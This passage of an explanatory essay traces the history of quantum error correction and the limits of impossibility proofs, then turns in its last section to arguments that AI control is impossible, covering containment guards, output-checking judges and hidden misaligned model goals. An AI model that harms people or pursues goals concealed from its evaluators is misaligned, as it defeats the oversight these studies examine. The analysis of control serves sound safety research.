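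Superconducting qubits cannot easily use transversal gates between patches, because each qubit in one patch would have to interact with its counterpart in the other. An alternative called lattice surgery joins two neighbouring patches by measuring checks that span their boundary, then separates them again. SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform “Quantum Surgery” To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) describes an ETH Zurich-led experiment that performed such an operation between superconducting logical qubits while correcting errors. *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits*, a November 2026 preprint, used the technique to transfer a logical state.

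These experiments leave out the non-Clifford gates that give a quantum computer its advantage. Those gates need specially prepared ancilla states, now called magic states, like the one Shor used for the Toffoli gate. In 2025 a neutral-atom team reported in *Nature* that it had distilled magic states on logical qubits, turning several imperfect states into a better one. But nobody has yet combined all the parts. *Magic state injection on IBM quantum processors above the distillation threshold*, a paper from early 2026, calls universal fault-tolerant computing an open problem because no experiment has protected a complete set of gates with the surface code. Lavasani and colleagues list magic states and real-time decoding as the next steps for their machine.

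### Discarding the bad runs

Some experiments with many more logical qubits detect errors without correcting them. The experimenter discards every run in which a check shows an error, a practice called postselection. *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* explains that this is attractive because a code of distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors but correct only about half as many. Its experiment ran circuits on 48 logical qubits using distance-2 codes, which can detect any single error but cannot correct any.

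In the largest recent example, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a computation with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit logical gates and 468 logical T gates, which are non-Clifford. IBM announced that the logical error rates were about ten times lower than the physical ones. The method again depends on detecting errors.

Postselection works for short computations, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the length of the computation. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of producing a detected error, about 37 per cent of runs survive 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps. Unruh had found the same exponential growth when he considered rerunning an uncorrected program until it worked. Long computations are therefore practical only with error correction, although experiments with postselection can still show that encoded gates work.

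### How many qubits factoring would take

Gidney's 2025 estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take under a million qubits assumed a gate error rate of 0.1 per cent and cycles of one microsecond. The best two-qubit gates have reached that error rate. Google's chip was fast enough, but its errors kept Λ near 2, and two-qubit gates were the largest source of those errors. Helios is accurate enough but thousands of times slower, so the same circuits would take decades.

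Several groups have since proposed designs that need fewer qubits:

| Estimate | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* | Atoms in linked modules | About 500,000 | 16 per cent longer than in a single module |
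| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) | Movable atoms | About 26,000 | Roughly a month to a year |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The design with movable atoms needs fewer qubits because it stores many logical qubits in each block of a code with long-distance connections. With 10,000 atoms it could run Shor's algorithm, but more slowly. Cat qubits, which store information in an oscillator, are built so that bit flips are very rare and the code can mainly correct phase flips. The qubit counts are not directly comparable, because each design depends on its own assumptions about error rates and speed. Nobody has built any of these machines at close to the required scale.

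### The old objections against the measurements

Landauer worried about gates that are always slightly wrong in the same way. Google's team tested the effect of such errors by adding small rotations to all the qubits. Larger codes did better than smaller ones when the checks detected errors less than about 20 per cent of the time, and worse above that rate, as the theorem predicts. Halving the rate of detected errors made a distance-15 repetition code about 250 times more reliable, close to the predicted factor of 2⁸, or 256. The surface code improved less steeply than predicted, perhaps because some errors were correlated.

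Measurement did not destroy the stored data either. A 250-cycle run of the distance-7 code includes 12,000 check measurements, and the logical qubit still lasts longer than any physical qubit on the chip.

Haroche and Raimond expected error correction to become extremely difficult beyond a few gates. The same run used about 42,000 two-qubit gates for its checks, roughly twice the number they thought necessary to factor 15. Those gates removed more errors than they added, but all they did was preserve one qubit for a quarter of a millisecond.

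The assumptions about noise have had a more limited test. On Helios, each check result was correlated only with results from the same cycle and the cycles just before and after it, so there was no sign of noise correlated over longer periods. Correlated errors occur on Google's chips, where leakage and stray interactions made up about 17 per cent of the estimated error budget. The radiation bursts are more dangerous, but they also hit qubits that researchers were measuring one at a time, without entangling them, so they have a different origin from the noise that Kalai conjectures.

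The Helios data also allow a rough check of Kalai's model. If his probability t is 0.0005, about half the error rate of the unprotected gates, then a third of the qubits should fail together about once in 12,000 cycles. That is nearly 50 times in the 580,000 cycles that the distance-7 code ran. Many of those events would have ruined the stored qubit, but only three runs failed. This is evidence against the model, but it does not refute the conjecture, because the model applies such errors to every pair of qubits and the conjecture predicts them only for entangled pairs.

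The least settled point is whether error rates stay constant as machines grow. On Google's chip, the checks detected errors 7.7 per cent of the time at distance 3, 8.5 per cent at distance 5 and 8.7 per cent at distance 7. The team attributes the rise to edge effects and unwanted couplings between qubits, and expects the rate to level off, but a machine with about 100 qubits is too small to confirm that.

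In these experiments, no code that corrects both kinds of flip went beyond distance 7, so Kalai's distance-15 example remains untested. No one has run a long computation with a complete set of logical gates, correcting errors as they occurred and without discarding runs, and shown that the whole computation became more reliable as the code grew.

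## Who solved it, and what the critics contributed

The theory behind these experiments took about two and a half years to work out, from Landauer's objection at Santa Fe in May 1994 to the threshold proofs of late 1996. Small groups in New Jersey, Oxford, Los Alamos, Jerusalem and Moscow, and at IBM's laboratory in New York State, built on each other's published work, and several of them made the same discovery independently. Nobody organised the work, and the solution was joint only in that no single group or field had all the parts.

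### From the objection to the theorem

Physicists were working on decoherence before 1994. MIT Technology Review reports that Isaac Chuang wrote his doctoral dissertation on it at Stanford, but that nothing anyone proposed seemed feasible. Quantum computers also had no compelling use at the time.

Shor's factoring algorithm gave them one in April 1994. He could not attend the Santa Fe conference in May, so the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani presented the algorithm there, and Landauer raised his objection at the same conference. Shor recalls that by the end of the year, number theorists, atomic physicists and computer scientists had all heard about the algorithm at their own conferences.

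The first codes came about a year and a half after Santa Fe, and others followed quickly. Steane's *Simple Quantum Error Correcting Codes*, written in May 1996, cites at least one new preprint on the subject for every month from November 1995 to April 1996.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1994 | Landauer objects at Santa Fe that quantum computers lack fault tolerance |
| June 1994 | Unruh submits his calculation of how fast a quantum memory decoheres |
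| October 1995 | Shor publishes the nine-qubit code |
| November 1995 | Steane dates his main paper on quantum codes |
| December 1995 | Calderbank and Shor release their general construction |
| February 1996 | The Los Alamos group releases its five-qubit code |
| April 1996 | The IBM group releases its five-qubit code, and Gottesman his work on stabilizer codes |
| May 1996 | Shor releases his fault-tolerant circuits |
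| August 1996 | Knill and Laflamme find a threshold for storage |
| Late 1996 | The Los Alamos and Jerusalem groups release thresholds for computation |
| 1997 | Kitaev publishes his own proof and describes the toric code |
| 1998 | *Science* publishes the full Los Alamos result |

Accounts differ on who first proved the threshold theorem. The review *Approaches to Quantum Error Correction* credits researchers at Los Alamos with proving it for storage and then for computation. Other histories name only Aharonov and Ben-Or. The answer depends on whether a threshold for storage counts, and whether the outline that the Los Alamos researchers released in 1996 counts as a proof.

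### The fields behind the ideas

Classical coding theory made the largest contribution, and much of it came through Bell Labs. Shor majored in mathematics at Caltech, where he also took several physics courses, and then studied applied mathematics at MIT. He never formally studied error-correcting codes, but he learned something about them from working in the mathematics centre at Bell Labs.

After finding the nine-qubit code, Shor reasoned by analogy with the history of ordinary codes. People had repeated messages for millennia to guard against errors, but Richard Hamming and others had found much more efficient codes only in the previous fifty years. So Shor tried to make a quantum version of Hamming's code. When he showed the result to Robert Calderbank, the two worked out the general construction.

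Stabilizer codes came from a similar conversation. Shor wanted to understand the structure of the five-qubit code, so he asked Neil Sloane, a coding theorist, how to calculate its symmetries. Sloane gave him a sample program from his research on a different problem. The symmetry groups in the two problems both had 5,160,960 elements, and they turned out to be the same group. Shor and Sloane investigated this coincidence with Calderbank and Eric Rains, and the work led them to the theory of stabilizer codes.

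Steane came from atomic physics. According to his University of Oxford biography, he wrote his doctoral thesis on laser cooling and then spent two years at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where Haroche and Raimond also worked. In *Some general remarks*, on the university's website, he mentions that he later started Oxford's ion-trap computing experiments. The magazine *Physics* printed a correction after describing him as mainly a theorist.

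But little in his theory depends on laser cooling. In *Multiple Particle Interference and Quantum Error Correction*, Steane starts from a question about the foundations of quantum mechanics, which is how several particles can interfere as a group. Take the state

(|000⟩ + e^(iφ)|111⟩)/√2

No measurement on only one or two of the three qubits can reveal the phase φ. But after a Hadamard gate on each qubit, measuring all three gives an even number of 1s with probability cos²(φ/2). The phase now affects whether the string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, which is what ordinary codes check. Steane learned the rest of what he needed from textbooks on coding theory, one of them co-written by Sloane.

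Steane's paper also contains an early form of the threshold. He found that if correction is perfect, suitable codes can protect a computation on a computer of any size as long as fewer than about 5.5 per cent of the qubits go wrong at each step. In his example, 10,000 physical qubits protect 1,000 logical ones for 10,000 steps. The computation would probably fail at an error rate of 4 per cent but almost certainly succeed at 3 per cent. Steane called perfect correction an unrealistic assumption and left noisy correction for later work.

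Wojciech Zurek, whose work on the physics of decoherence Steane cites, helped to find the five-qubit code and prove the threshold theorem at Los Alamos. He and William Wootters had also written the 1982 no-cloning paper. Wootters belonged to the IBM group that found the five-qubit code independently, according to the review *Quantum Error Correction* (2019). Both men therefore helped to show that the no-cloning theorem does not rule out quantum codes.

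The IBM group, which also included Charles Bennett, David DiVincenzo and John Smolin, had been working on communication. In quantum teleportation, two distant people use a shared pair of entangled particles to transfer a quantum state. Noise spoils the entanglement, so the group was looking for ways to purify it by turning many imperfect pairs into fewer good ones. In *Quantum Milestones, 1995*, Lindley (2025) quotes DiVincenzo calling Shor's work "revelatory" and reports that it influenced the group's research on noisy channels.

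Michael Ben-Or came from theoretical computer science. In 1988 he, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson had shown how a network of ordinary computers can calculate correctly even if some are faulty or dishonest. Kitaev's toric code draws on the physics of materials, as his comparison with a magnetic disk suggests.

Preskill wrote that quantum error correction arose "at the interface of physics and computer science", and the backgrounds of the people who developed it support him. Dyakonov, in *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?* (2006), instead attributes fault-tolerant computing to Shor and "other mathematicians". He complains that most physicists who invoke the threshold theorem neither understand it nor care how it works. He may well be right about them, but physicists also helped prove the theorem.

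### What the independent discoveries suggest

Nearly every important step had at least two discoverers. Shor and Steane each found the first codes and the general construction. Groups at Los Alamos and IBM each found the five-qubit code, and *Quantum Computing and Error Correction* credits the same two groups with finding the general conditions for correcting errors. Gottesman worked out stabilizer codes at the same time as Shor, Sloane and their colleagues. Three groups obtained thresholds.

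Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others that the solution was easy to find. By 1996, everyone looking for a five-qubit code knew that quantum codes existed, and two groups could find the same one by computer search. Similarly, the Los Alamos and Jerusalem groups both obtained their thresholds by applying Shor's fault-tolerant construction repeatedly.

Only Shor and Steane had to discover that quantum codes were possible. The published version of Steane's paper cites Shor's, but Steane revised the text after submitting it, so the citation does not show when he learned of Shor's code. Shor says Steane discovered the seven-qubit code and the general construction around the same time as he did.

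The necessary ideas were much older. Hamming published his code in 1950, the no-cloning theorem dates from 1982, and Peres described the three-qubit code in 1985. MIT Endicott House's *Tomorrow's Computer, Yesterday* describes a 1981 conference that brought together nearly 50 researchers, including Landauer, from physics and computer science, two fields that "rarely rubbed shoulders". Yet nobody produced a code that corrected both bit flips and phase flips until 14 years after the conference.

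Stating the problem clearly was not enough to get it solved either, since Landauer had been asking about imperfect machinery for years. The factoring algorithm gave many more people a reason to work on the problem, including some who knew coding theory. Deutsch and his colleagues had started earlier and understood quantum mechanics as well as anyone, but their symmetry tests did not use classical coding theory and needed far more resources.

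The solution therefore seems to have required knowledge of both physics and coding theory, but not necessarily a team with members from each field, since Steane combined the two largely by reading. One case cannot rule out other routes, but two people solved the problem within months of each other, which suggests that it had become manageable for someone with the right knowledge and a reason to try.

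### What the critics contributed

Some of the people who solved the problem had earlier published reasons for pessimism. Chuang, Laflamme, Shor and Zurek had derived a limit that decoherence places on factoring. In 1997 Chuang and three other physicists introduced approximate error correction, which Spencer and colleagues describe as extending the theory beyond simple flips of single qubits. Peter Knight, who had shown with Martin Plenio why faster gates bring more noise, had co-authored a proposal for a code by March 1996.

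Landauer never designed a code, but DiVincenzo and Loss credit him with "nudging" them and others towards the right questions. They say his criticism made Shor and Steane consider whether a quantum computer could restore its signals after all. Kalai, a later critic, also thinks the early criticism was instrumental in developing error correction.

DiVincenzo and Loss wrote their essay for Landauer's seventieth birthday, when people could be expected to be generous. Steane's paper is better evidence because he wrote it while the work was under way. He cites Landauer's point that decoherence is a basic part of quantum theory, so that ignoring it is "an 'idealisation too far'". He also cites Unruh's calculation for an unprotected computer, then asks how redundancy could stabilise such a machine. Shor mentions Landauer's objection in his memoir but does not say that it prompted him to look for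 a code.

People would have noticed the problem without Landauer. Deutsch proposed his symmetry tests in 1993, before there was a quantum factoring algorithm to protect. Landauer identified signal restoration as what quantum computers seemed to lack, so anyone looking for a solution knew what it had to do. But he also discouraged people from looking. DiVincenzo and Loss say that he contributed to the belief that quantum error correction was impossible, and that as late as 1995 people thought the subject could not exist.

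His influence on hardware is easier to trace. DiVincenzo says that Landauer's demand for a description of real apparatus motivated his own early design, which used the tip of an atomic force microscope to read and change the spins of atomic nuclei. By 1997 he considered that design naive. He and Loss thought that Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller's proposals, including one for trapped ions, had largely passed "the Landauer test". They also listed five things that any proposed hardware must provide:

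- a known set of quantum states, with a way to add more qubits
- a way to put the qubits into a simple starting state
- decoherence slow enough for error correction to work
- precisely controlled gates
- measurements of specific qubits

For the third requirement, they suggested that a qubit should keep its phase for a million times as long as a gate takes, based on the thresholds known at the time. Lists like this became a standard way to assess new designs.

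Unruh saw criticism as part of solving the problems. Landauer had compared enthusiasm for quantum computing to influenza. In Peterson's article of January 1995, Unruh replied that the diseases were the practical problems, not quantum computing itself, and that "someone must try to cure" them. He added that nobody would solve the problems without first recognising and worrying about them.

Doubts about quantum computing had already helped the field once. Shor based his factoring algorithm partly on an earlier algorithm by the computer scientist Dan Simon. Shor says he has been told that Simon set out to prove that quantum computers had no advantage, and instead found a problem on which they had one.

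### Landauer's concession

Landauer changed his mind about error correction. Laflamme presented the threshold result at a large scientific meeting in Seattle on 17 February 1997, and the *New York Times* ran an article on quantum computers the next day. John K. Clark described the article on an internet mailing list the day it ran and quoted Landauer's reaction to the new codes: "Nobody was more surprised than I was. I had been too pessimistic". Clark added that Landauer was still not convinced that a quantum computer would ever be practical.

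Clark's post is a second-hand source, but DiVincenzo and Loss describe the same change of view later that year. They write that the new theory impressed Landauer and convinced him that quantum computing was less hopeless than he had thought. They add that he still took a "slightly jaundiced view" and would keep reminding theorists that codes did not solve the problems in the laboratory.

Landauer therefore gave up the claim that errors could not be corrected, but he still doubted whether anyone could build the machine. He died in 1999, long before experiments showed a larger code outperforming a smaller one. In 2021 Physics Today wrote that it was hard to say whether he would by then have conceded that a quantum computer would probably work.

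### Hagar's dissenting history

The philosopher of physics Amit Hagar tells the story less favourably in *Peter Shor Saved Quantum Computing. Nobody Read the Fine Print*. He accepts the theorem and praises Preskill for being honest about the gap between a proof and a working machine, but objects to how others used the theorem. He writes that it "converted a question of principle into a question of degree" and moved quantum computing from "probably impossible" to "extremely hard". In his view, this change brought in government money and start-up companies, while the theorem's conditions disappeared from press releases "because caveats do not raise money".

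Shor likewise says the theorem led to an outburst of work on how to build quantum computers. He says it showed that they might be technologically possible, though still very difficult.

Hagar gives no examples of misleading press releases, but *Los Alamos Theorists Correct for Quantum Weirdness* (1997), Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement of Laflamme's talk, partly fits his description. In it Laflamme says, "There is no fundamental limit to quantum computing." He also states the main condition, that the hardware must reach a threshold level of accuracy, and the release warns that the first machine may be decades away. But the release does not give the threshold or mention that the proof restricts how errors may be correlated.

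Hagar exaggerates when he says the field "had been declared dead" before Shor's code. None of the main critics had published such a verdict, and in January 1995 Unruh still spoke of "the promise of this exciting field". The title is also unfair to researchers, who were publicly disputing the theorem's assumptions about noise by 2001.

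## What an argument of impossibility in principle can establish

Hagar writes that the threshold theorem turned a question of principle into one of degree, which assumes that the critics had an argument of principle to begin with. An in-principle impossibility argument claims that, given stated assumptions, no amount of skill or resources could reach a goal, so it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Several weaker claims look similar.

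An argument of impossibility in principle can prove that a particular method fails. Eastin and Knill's result, for example, covers transversal gates but not Shor's use of measurement. Computer scientists use the term "no-go theorem" for results like this. The blog post *no go theorems* (rjlipton, 2013) applies the term to results showing that a certain style of argument cannot prove something.

Another kind of argument is an estimate that a task would take too many resources. Haroche and Raimond made such an estimate for factoring, but it applied only to a machine without error correction. These estimates change with the method, as shown by the falling number of qubits thought necessary to factor a 2,048-bit number.

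People can also easily mistake ignorance of a method for evidence that none exists. Landauer admitted making this mistake about reversible computers, which avoid discarding information and so can run on very little energy. For years every design used either impractical machinery or chemical reactions, and he looked for a deep reason why there were no electrical ones. Then Konstantin Likharev designed one with superconducting junctions. "There was no deep mystery!" Landauer wrote. By 1992 engineers had proposed versions using ordinary chip technology. Landauer suspected that these came so late partly because most people interested in reversible computing were computer scientists and physicists, who did not design circuits.

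### The parts of a no-go theorem

The critics of quantum computing also had a real theorem on their side. Physicists call such results no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines one as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions contradicts certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption has to go. The philosopher of physics Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, distinguishes these parts:

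- the goal that seems to be out of reach
- the physical assumptions
- the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions
- the framework for the proof, such as a physical theory, a model or pure mathematics
- in some cases, established physics that would have to be false if someone reached the goal

The proof shows that these cannot all hold, but it does not determine which one to give up. People usually give up the goal, because it is the only part nobody has established. Dardashti thinks this is often too hasty, especially when nobody has examined the choice of mathematics.

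His main example comes from particle physics. In the 1960s, physicists wanted to unite the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different types of particle. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that a theory could contain both but could not mix them. Most work on the problem stopped. Within a few years, three groups had found a way to mix them, now called supersymmetry.

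Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that the symmetries must form a Lie algebra, the standard mathematical description of continuous symmetries. The new theories used a more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s. None of the three groups had set out to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. Experiments have not found supersymmetry in nature, but the theories are mathematically consistent.

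Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes" and more useful as guides to which assumption to change. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) also treats them as guides to other ways of reaching a goal. This advice best suits theorems with at least one poorly supported assumption. Dardashti accepts that the case for impossibility becomes stronger if people have tried the alternatives and all of them have failed.

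### From "no copying" to "no redundancy"

Dividing the quantum argument into these parts shows where it failed:

| Part | No-cloning theorem | Argument against error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ruled out | A machine that copies any unknown qubit | Any use of redundancy to protect an unknown qubit |
| Framework | Quantum mechanics | Quantum mechanics |
| Assumptions | Quantum processes are linear, and one machine must work for every state | The same, plus the assumption that redundancy requires copies |
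| Result | Proved, and still true | Refuted by the codes of 1995 and 1996 |

The extra assumption, that redundancy requires copying data, came from ordinary computers, where it had always been true. It seemed too obvious to state, so nobody had to defend it.

Dardashti points out that if reaching one goal would also achieve a second, less demanding one, a proof that the first is impossible does not show that the second is impossible too. For example, perfect copies of a qubit would have made it possible to protect the data, but an entangled code protects the data without them.

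*Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) describes a similar gap. Bell's inequalities limit how closely measurements at two distant places can agree if only local causes affect each result. Quantum mechanics predicts violations of these limits, and experiments confirm them, so no locally causal theory can replace quantum mechanics. But the inequalities do not rule out building an ordinary machine that reproduces the same statistics, for example by computer simulation.

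The no-cloning theorem still applies to quantum error-correcting codes and limits how small they can be. The threshold theorem is also compatible with some impossibility results. For example, Aharonov and Ben-Or helped to prove a limit on computers without fresh ancillas. Unlike the critics' argument, this limit covers every code and circuit, although it too depends on the kind of noise.

### Von Neumann's proof about hidden variables

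Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the odds of a measurement result. Some physicists wondered whether extra "hidden" variables fix each result in advance, as the motions of individual molecules underlie the statistics of a gas. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that many readers took to rule this out.

Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum, R + S, equals the average of R plus the average of S, even if no experiment can measure R and S together. This is true of every quantum state, but he also applied it to states with hidden variables, in which each quantity has one definite value and its average is that value. Measuring an electron's spin along the x direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units, and so does measuring it along y. Measuring the sum of the two gives √2 or −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so no state seems able to have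 definite values for all three quantities.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, rejected the assumption. Measuring the sum is a separate experiment, with the magnet at a third angle, so a single result need not equal the sum of the results of two measurements that were not made. Only the average for the sum has to equal the sum of the two averages. If the spin points along x, the averages for x and y are 1 and 0. The third experiment gives √2 about 85 per cent of the time and −√2 about 15 per cent, which averages to 1. Bell also gave a simple model in which a hidden number fixes every result for a single spin and the averages match quantum mechanics.

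The philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935 (Mermin and Schack 2018, *Homer nodded*), but few people noticed. As late as 1963, two physicists called von Neumann's proof a "rather decisive answer", eleven years after David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory.

Bell found a similar problem in an argument based on a stronger theorem by Andrew Gleason. The argument took for granted that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. "The danger in fact was not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions", Bell wrote. The assumption that redundancy requires copies was also implicit.

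Historians still disagree about how much von Neumann claimed. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann meant only that hidden variables would require a theory with a different structure. Dieks follows Jeffrey Bub in reading the rule about averages as a definition of the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together. Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a real restriction. On either reading, the proof does not rule out every possible hidden-variable theory.

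### Noisy channels

According to Scientific American, engineers before 1948 made messages more reliable by using more power or by repeating them. Suppose a channel flips one bit in ten. A receiver that takes a majority vote needs 23 copies of each bit to get the error rate below one in a million. With this method, the rate of communication falls towards zero as the error rate does.

Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed in 1948 that the rate does not have to fall to zero. A channel has a capacity C, and at any rate below C there are codes that make errors as rare as anyone wants. For a channel that flips each bit with probability p,

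C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When each bit has a probability p = 0.1 of being flipped, the channel's capacity C is about 0.53 message bits per bit sent. Sending two bits per message bit is therefore enough to reach an error rate of one in a million, or one in a trillion, if the code works on long enough blocks. The American Mathematical Society explains that Shannon proved this by showing that a code chosen at random is very likely to work.

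Nobody had proved the belief that Shannon overturned. Engineers had generalised it from the methods they knew. His theorem replaced it with a real limit, the channel capacity C, above which reliable communication is impossible.

Landauer complained that many researchers later took Shannon's formula to mean that sending a bit always uses a minimum amount of energy. The formula was for one kind of transmission line, and Shannon never claimed it applied to all communication. Landauer gave counterexamples in which sending a bit slowly enough loses arbitrarily little energy.

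### Perpetual motion

Physicists still hold that perpetual motion is impossible, although they have had to correct one of the arguments for this. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that tracks individual molecules and uses this information to get work out of their random motion. A machine with such a demon could run forever on the heat of its surroundings, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

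Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor argued that Maxwell's demon must fail because it needs light to see a molecule, and the energy of the light is lost. Many physicists accepted this, but as Landauer pointed out, Brillouin and Gabor had considered only one way of making the measurement and had no reason to think it was the best. In the explanation that replaced theirs, measuring can use up as little energy as anyone likes, but the demon has to reset its record after each measurement, and resetting gives off heat.

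Brillouin and Gabor were right that Maxwell's demon fails, although their argument did not prove it. The laws of thermodynamics rule it out independently, and they apply to every machine, whatever its design. Those laws rest on empirical evidence, so the conclusion is only as certain as they are, but they are among the best-tested in physics.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

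But it is often easy to prove that a particular program stops. For example, a program must stop if all its loops run a fixed number of times. *are impossibility proofs possible* (rjlipton, 2009) mentions Terminator, a Microsoft project that had good success at finding out whether real programs could hang. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that people can choose to use only programs they know will stop.

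Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, just as the no-cloning theorem rules out a single machine that copies every state. A programmer who needs a guarantee for only one program can write that program so that the proof is easy. This matters for arguments about AI alignment that rely on Turing's theorem.

The computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed the same flexibility among engineers. In a 1989 survey of impossibility proofs, quoted in aphyr's *impossibility proofs*, she wrote that most developers keep trying even after someone has proved their aim impossible. She thought they might be able to settle for something slightly less, so their persistence was not necessarily stubbornness.

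### Why the remembered cases mislead

Dardashti ends with a list of no-go theorems that physicists have got around. It includes the theorems of von Neumann and of Coleman and Mandula, and a proof that certain particles cannot be simulated on a grid, which physicists avoided by adding an extra dimension to the grid. He says one could infer from this list that people will find ways around today's theorems too. But he chose these theorems because people had got around them, so the list doesn't show how often that happens.

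Landauer made a stronger claim about the physical limits of computing: "All of the first answers have been misleading." But he was describing one field, and many of those answers were informal guesses. He also warned that his account was a personal view, not disciplined history.

Sceptics who turn out to be wrong make better stories than sceptics who are right, because ideas that are correctly rejected tend to be dropped and forgotten. The no-cloning theorem itself came out of such a rejection. In the early 1980s the physicist Nick Herbert proposed sending signals faster than light by copying quantum states, and Wootters, Zurek and Dieks showed that the copying was impossible. The theorem is famous, but few people remember Herbert's proposal. Choosing quantum error correction as a precedent introduces the opposite bias, because anyone who cites it already knows that the critics lost.

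Working out how often impossibility arguments fail would take a base rate, and a useful one would need:

- a definition, fixed in advance, that separates theorems from cost estimates and from failures to find a method
- a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every impossibility claim in certain journals over a given period
- enough time for mistakes to come to light, since a count made in 1960 would probably have recorded von Neumann's proof as a success
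- a rule for scoring the results

Neither Dardashti nor Landauer attempted such a count. Lynch's survey, *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, is closer to a suitable list, but it covers only one field. Researchers would still have to find out how often engineers achieved their practical aims despite the proofs.

Scoring would be difficult even with a good list. The proof of the no-cloning theorem is correct, but the theorem doesn't rule out what people thought it did, so it could count as a success or a failure. Impossibility arguments would look far more reliable if we counted correct proofs than if we counted arguments that ruled out what people thought they did.

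## Claims that aligning AI is impossible in principle

Several researchers have argued that no method could align or control an advanced AI system. Some of their arguments contain real theorems, but like the no-cloning theorem, these may rule out less than they seem to.

### Checking an arbitrary program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base their argument on the halting problem. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human, and containing it means preventing it from harming people. They published a journal version in 2021. The argument has four steps:

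1. A guard that contains a program must stop it if it would harm people and let it run otherwise.
2. The guard must therefore be able to tell whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
3. No algorithm can do this for every program.
4. A superintelligence could run any program at all, so the guard cannot count on meeting only easy cases.

The third step is a theorem with a short proof. For any program T, we can write a new one that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if T eventually stops. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

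But the theorem is about a detector that is right every time, and a guard can be useful without one. It could stop every program it cannot prove harmless. This would block some harmless programs, which breaks the rule in the first step, but it would still protect people. Many compilers, which translate programs into machine code, likewise reject programs they cannot verify, including some that would have run correctly.

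Such a guard might block nearly every program worth running. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, and which works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world, so those restrictions would make it useless. They may be right, but their argument rests on a judgement about what a useful AI needs, and the theorem does not support that judgement.

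Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. Among simple programs of the same size, a "busy beaver" is one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify all busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unsolved. An online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases in 2024.

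Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can tell, for every possible AI, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. But they reject the conclusion that alignment is impossible, because developers do not have to align an arbitrary AI. Developers can start with components that provably have the right property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

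Their simplest design uses a function they call a judge, which checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a standard one that the judge accepts. The system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, whatever the AI inside it does. The proof requires only that the AI and the judge both finish running, which a limit on the number of steps can guarantee.

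The difficulty is now writing the judge, which Melo and colleagues leave unsolved. Judging single outputs is also not enough for an AI that acts repeatedly, because a series of acceptable actions could together cause harm. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle, but the check may still take far too long in practice. Testing every input of 20 bits takes about a million runs, while testing every input of 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰¹. They have therefore shown that a guarantee is logically possible, but not that anyone can get a useful one.

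The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case against control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). According to Melo and colleagues, he and his co-author Brcic have also compiled several proofs that nobody can reliably determine certain properties of an arbitrary AI system. However many such results there are, if each is about arbitrary systems, developers can avoid them all by building a system whose properties are easier to prove. To show that control is impossible in principle, someone would have to prove that no such system could be both capable and controllable.

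### What evidence can show about a model's goals

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, argues that nobody could know that a model was aligned, even if it was. Marcus Arvan is a philosopher, and his argument concerns large language models, the AI systems that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. It rests on three premises:

1. Researchers can learn a model's goals only from evidence, such as its answers in tests and measurements of its internal workings.
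2. Any set of evidence fits endlessly many goals that differ only in situations nobody has observed yet.
3. Some of those goals are misaligned.

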